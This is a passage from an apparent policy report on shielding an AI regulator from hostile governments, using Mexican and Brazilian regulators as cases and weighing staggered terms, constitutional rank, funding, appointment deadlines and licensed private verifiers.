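| Time since the government took office | Members left | Chance that a major decision passes | Ordinary decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 7 | 85% | Possible |
| End of year 1 | 6 | 66% | Possible |
| End of year 2 | 5 | 33% | Possible |
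| End of year 3 | 4 | 0 | Possible if all four attend |
| End of year 4 | 3 | 0 | Impossible |

The board can no longer make major decisions after the third vacancy, or any decisions after the fourth. It is already much weaker after the second, because major decisions need five votes and only five members remain. If each member independently has an 80 per cent chance of voting in favour, a major decision has about a 33 per cent chance of passing (0.8⁵). One member loyal to the government could then veto every major decision while the board still appears to work. Real members see the same evidence and tend to agree, so the chances of passing would fall less steeply than in the table.

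López Obrador's presidency roughly followed this timetable. COFECE fell to four members after 33 months and IFT after 39, even though he had filled two seats at COFECE and one at IFT. If a member with several years left resigns in the first year, the board reaches each later stage a year sooner.

A government that wants to use the board can fill its seats. It would appoint four of the seven members within four years, one short of the five votes it needs for major decisions, and the fifth a year later. Staggered terms therefore protect a board only if the government loses the next election. VEJA's *Reeleito, Lula poderá indicar nomes para todas as cadeiras de agências reguladoras* (2026) reports that Lula, after his re-election, will be able to nominate someone for every seat at Brazil's federal agencies. His government wants to speed up the nominations before a new Senate with a right-wing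 majority takes office.

### Letting members stay until someone replaces them

If the law lets members whose terms have ended stay until a successor takes over, the board still has seven members after four years without appointments and can take every kind of decision. Refusing to nominate then leaves a seat empty only if a member dies or resigns.

A government could get round this rule in at least four ways.

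- It could press members to resign. Four commissioners at Mexico's energy regulator left this way within months, and the chair later followed. In the example, three resignations would end major decisions and four would end all of them.
- It could replace members selectively. After four years, four of the seven would be past the end of their terms, and the government could end any one member's service by nominating a successor. Members in that position have a reason not to annoy it. This works best where a simple majority confirms nominees.
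- It could repeal the rule, if it has a majority in the legislature.
- In the United States, the president could simply dismiss the members who stayed on.

The rule also weakens accountability. A legislature that likes the existing members can refuse to confirm anyone else and keep them in office for years after voters have chosen a different government.

A limit on the extra time would reduce both problems. A one-year limit, for example, would delay every stage in the table by a year. The board would keep the power to make major decisions for nearly all of a four-year government, but would lose it two years before the end of a Mexican president's six-year term.

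The voting rule could also change to require two thirds of the members in office for major decisions, so that a board of four could still make them with three votes. The board would no longer suddenly lose that ability at the third vacancy, but three people could then block a product used by millions.

Under a law that covers all of Brazil's regulatory agencies, senior officials fill empty board seats until the Senate confirms a new director. The board proposes the officials and the president chooses three. They serve in turn for up to 180 days each, according to Congresso em Foco, so the three can cover one vacancy for about eighteen months. They must meet the same professional requirements as directors and obey the same bans on party and business ties.

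The ANPD's experience is less encouraging. One of its five seats fell vacant in November 2025, but the board did not finish voting on its list of substitutes until 30 June 2026 (ANPD, *Voto Nº 3/2026/GABDIR1/CD*, 2026, and attached votes). Two more terms were due to end in November and December 2026. With three seats empty, all three people on the list would be needed at once, and nobody would be left to take over after 180 days. The three are the heads of regulation, enforcement and technological innovation, and the innovation unit is building the AI centre.

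Substitutes also make it easier for a president not to nominate permanent directors. In December 2024 Lula nominated 14 directors for eight agencies but none for the electricity regulator, Aneel, where officials from the agency's list of substitutes were to fill the vacancies. The board keeps its quorum, but with temporary members whom the president chose without a Senate vote.

### How to judge the cost in accountability

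Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's three-part test of accountability, under which outsiders should be able to see an institution's reasoning, make it justify its decisions, and impose consequences when it does badly. Protection against a hostile majority mostly weakens outsiders' power to impose consequences and need not weaken the other two parts. Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that American courts can check whether an agency gave its true reasons and considered the evidence, even when they can't judge whether a technical decision was correct. The law could hold an AI regulator to that standard however well it protects the regulator's members.

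### Constitutional rank

For six years, constitutional status kept López Obrador from merging COFECE and IFT into a larger body, filling their boards with loyalists or imposing his pay cuts on them. It did not stop him from cutting their budgets or leaving board seats empty. The protection lasted until his party's coalition had the votes to amend the constitution.

Mexico's national electoral institute also has constitutional rank, but governments have still tried to encroach on it. INE (2025), the institute's collection of Supreme Court disputes about its own powers, describes the temptation to interfere as present throughout the institute's existence. The disputes concern its budget and even its right to bring such cases.

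Constitutional protection is the option that weakens accountability most, because even a majority with a good reason to change the regulator needs two thirds of Congress. The problem would be especially serious for AI, since legislators who write a mandate this year cannot know what the systems will be like in five years. They could reduce the problem by putting only the rules on appointment, dismissal and funding in the constitution and leaving the regulator's tasks to ordinary law. A hostile majority could then take away the tasks, but would have to do so openly, one law at a time.

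### Treaty commitments

The trade agreement with the United States and Canada probably stopped Mexico from moving all competition and telecoms regulation into ministries. The two separate bodies it created instead have existed for just over a year, and neither has its predecessor's autonomy. EU law protected regulators more, because the European Commission can take a government to court, but Spain's energy regulator still took two decades to regain its tariff powers.

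A treaty protects a regulator only if another party is willing to enforce it. Trading partners have other priorities, but they might care more about a neighbour's AI regulator than about its telecoms regulator, because a dangerous AI model can harm people in any country. This is speculation for now, since no trade agreement in these cases contains an equally specific duty on AI oversight. Treaties also reduce accountability, because voters have little say in the negotiations and can change the rule afterwards only by persuading their government to renegotiate or withdraw.

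### Own revenue

Brazil's government can freeze its regulators' spending however much they collect in fees, so fee income may not protect a regulator from a hostile budget committee. A speaker at a Senate hearing called such an agency "autonomous on paper and held back in practice" (Senado Federal). *Autonomia Financeira das Agências Reguladoras dos Setores de Infraestrutura no Brasil* (2016) reported a freeze of R$66 million at Aneel. *Corte pressiona agências e ameaça fiscalização* (Correio Braziliense, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the government blocked about 18 per cent of the budgets of all the federal agencies, as part of a R$22.1 billion freeze.

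Brazil's federal audit court has tried to fix this with a ruling, TCU (2026), that gave the president's office 180 days to present a plan for putting the financial autonomy of twelve agencies, including the ANPD, into practice. Until then, whenever the budget office proposes less than an agency requested, it must show that the money covers essential running costs and inspections. However, the plan must comply with existing fiscal law, and the ruling did not prevent the freeze in May.

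The court cited the telecoms regulator, Anatel, as a good example. A 2017 ruling had given it predictable funding for essential work such as inspections. A guaranteed minimum for specific tasks may therefore protect a regulator better than a right to its own income. It also weakens accountability less, because the legislature still controls the rest of the budget.

An AI regulator funded by fees could depend on a few companies. If five developers paid equal shares, it would lose a fifth of its income when one of them left the country or refused to pay. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees company auditors in the United States, has a better arrangement, which Kalkar and colleagues recommend as a model. The law requires companies to pay, and another public authority, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the budget.

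### Appointment deadlines that courts enforce

The best evidence that deadlines speed up nominations comes from the first appointments to COFECE, when a temporary rule gave President Enrique Peña Nieto ten days to send his nominations to the Senate. He received the list on 9 August 2013 and sent seven names on 19 August, the last permitted day (SCJN). His later nominations, which had no deadline, took between 105 and 330 days. The president and the regulator were the same, although filling a whole new board was more prominent than filling one seat.

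A court order made López Obrador appoint commissioners to COFECE, as a deadline would have, but only after almost a year, and IFT never got such an order. A court-ordered appointment also restores a board only while the regulator exists, and COFECE lasted about two and a half more years.

A deadline would be stronger with a default that fills the seat when politicians do not. Under the 2013 rule, the president could appoint someone from the list directly after two Senate rejections for the same seat, but there was no default if the president failed to act. A law could give the seat to the best-qualified candidate on the list if the president misses the deadline. This would reduce accountability slightly, because elected politicians would lose their choice only by failing to make it. However, a deadline achieves little where a president can dismiss members at will.

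### Functions spread over several bodies

The number of oversight bodies matters less than whether different people control them. Spreading work over several regulators slowed López Obrador down. He controlled the energy regulator by 2019, but COFECE still took it to the Supreme Court over a merger and won. The separation lasted until 2024, when one bill abolished seven bodies. After INAI closed, Congress divided INAI's work among hundreds of offices, most of which now judge appeals against their own institutions.

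Federal systems offer a stronger separation, because different voters elect the federal and state governments. Three of Mexico's state transparency commissions were still working in August 2026, twenty months after the federal reform. In the United States, several states have passed AI laws while Congress has not. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes how, after a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, the federal government turned to using funding to discourage them.

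Dividing AI oversight among several bodies makes it unclear who is responsible. If a federal office tests a model, a state licenses its use and a third body handles complaints, each can blame the others after an accident, and voters may not know whom to punish.

### A wide public

Anvisa, Brazil's health regulator, defied President Bolsonaro over children's vaccines with the help of public support and its director's fixed term. Mexico's information commission, INAI, had mostly professional users and lacked that public support.

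In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86 per cent of American respondents supported mandatory independent safety standards even if AI development slowed down. But people who support the idea in a survey may not defend a particular office that few have heard of. Campaign groups may not be able to make up for this. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* reports that their monitoring has become less effective as governments have retreated from regulation.

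An AI regulator would be more likely to win public support if it handled complaints about problems people recognise, such as a refused loan or a chatbot that harmed a child. Handling complaints is the only option on the list that increases accountability, but a regulator that needs to be popular may neglect rare, severe risks that nobody has complained about yet.

### Licensed private verification organisations

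Another approach is to keep most of the experts outside government. A public authority licenses private organisations, which supporters of this approach call independent verification organisations, to test AI systems against set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American laws up to October 2026 shows that these organisations have quickly become popular.

| Law or proposal | What it does |
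|---|---|
| California SB 813, September 2026 | A state agency can designate organisations; developers don't have to use them |
| Connecticut HB 5222, May 2026 | Pilot with up to five organisations; verified companies get some help in civil lawsuits |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Annual independent audits for large frontier developers from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Assessment every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses |

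None of these schemes has yet faced a hostile government, and the Latin American cases include no equivalent, so nobody knows what the model would prevent or for how long. It does address two problems seen in those cases. Private organisations can pay market salaries, and a president's pay cap would not apply to their staff. They can also work for insurers, foreign governments and several states at once, so they could survive losing one government's support.

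The weak point of these organisations is the licence. A hostile government could stop issuing licences, give them to friendly organisations or repeal the requirement that developers use licensed organisations. If the licensing authority is in the Commerce Department, the president can dismiss its head. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to shield the authority from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps, and that it need not be a government body. A legislature that adopts this model would still have to protect a small public body, or its private substitute, from the next majority.

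Private verifiers also need protection from the companies they test. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Today, AI developers mostly choose and pay their own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies should have to pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator for each job and pay for completed work whatever the result. Neither companies nor evaluators would have a say in running the fund.

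Voluntary versions of this idea are weaker. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to finance its Oversight Board for six years, and separate trustees must approve the removal of any board member. But the board depends on Meta to refill the trust. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a foundation that would judge who really controls the AI laboratories. A levy on the laboratories and institutional investors would fund it, and it would need two years' funding before publishing its first judgement. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) prefers philanthropic money for a body that watches for AI systems escaping human control, but warns that foundations close to a government can attach conditions.

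Private verification could greatly reduce accountability. Voters can't remove a private evaluator, and its working papers may be trade secrets. Kalkar and colleagues limit this problem by treating an evaluator's findings as evidence, leaving a regulator or court to decide whether a model may stay on the market. A government can then ignore findings it dislikes, but it can't as easily stop the evaluator from producing them, provided that the law also requires a public summary.
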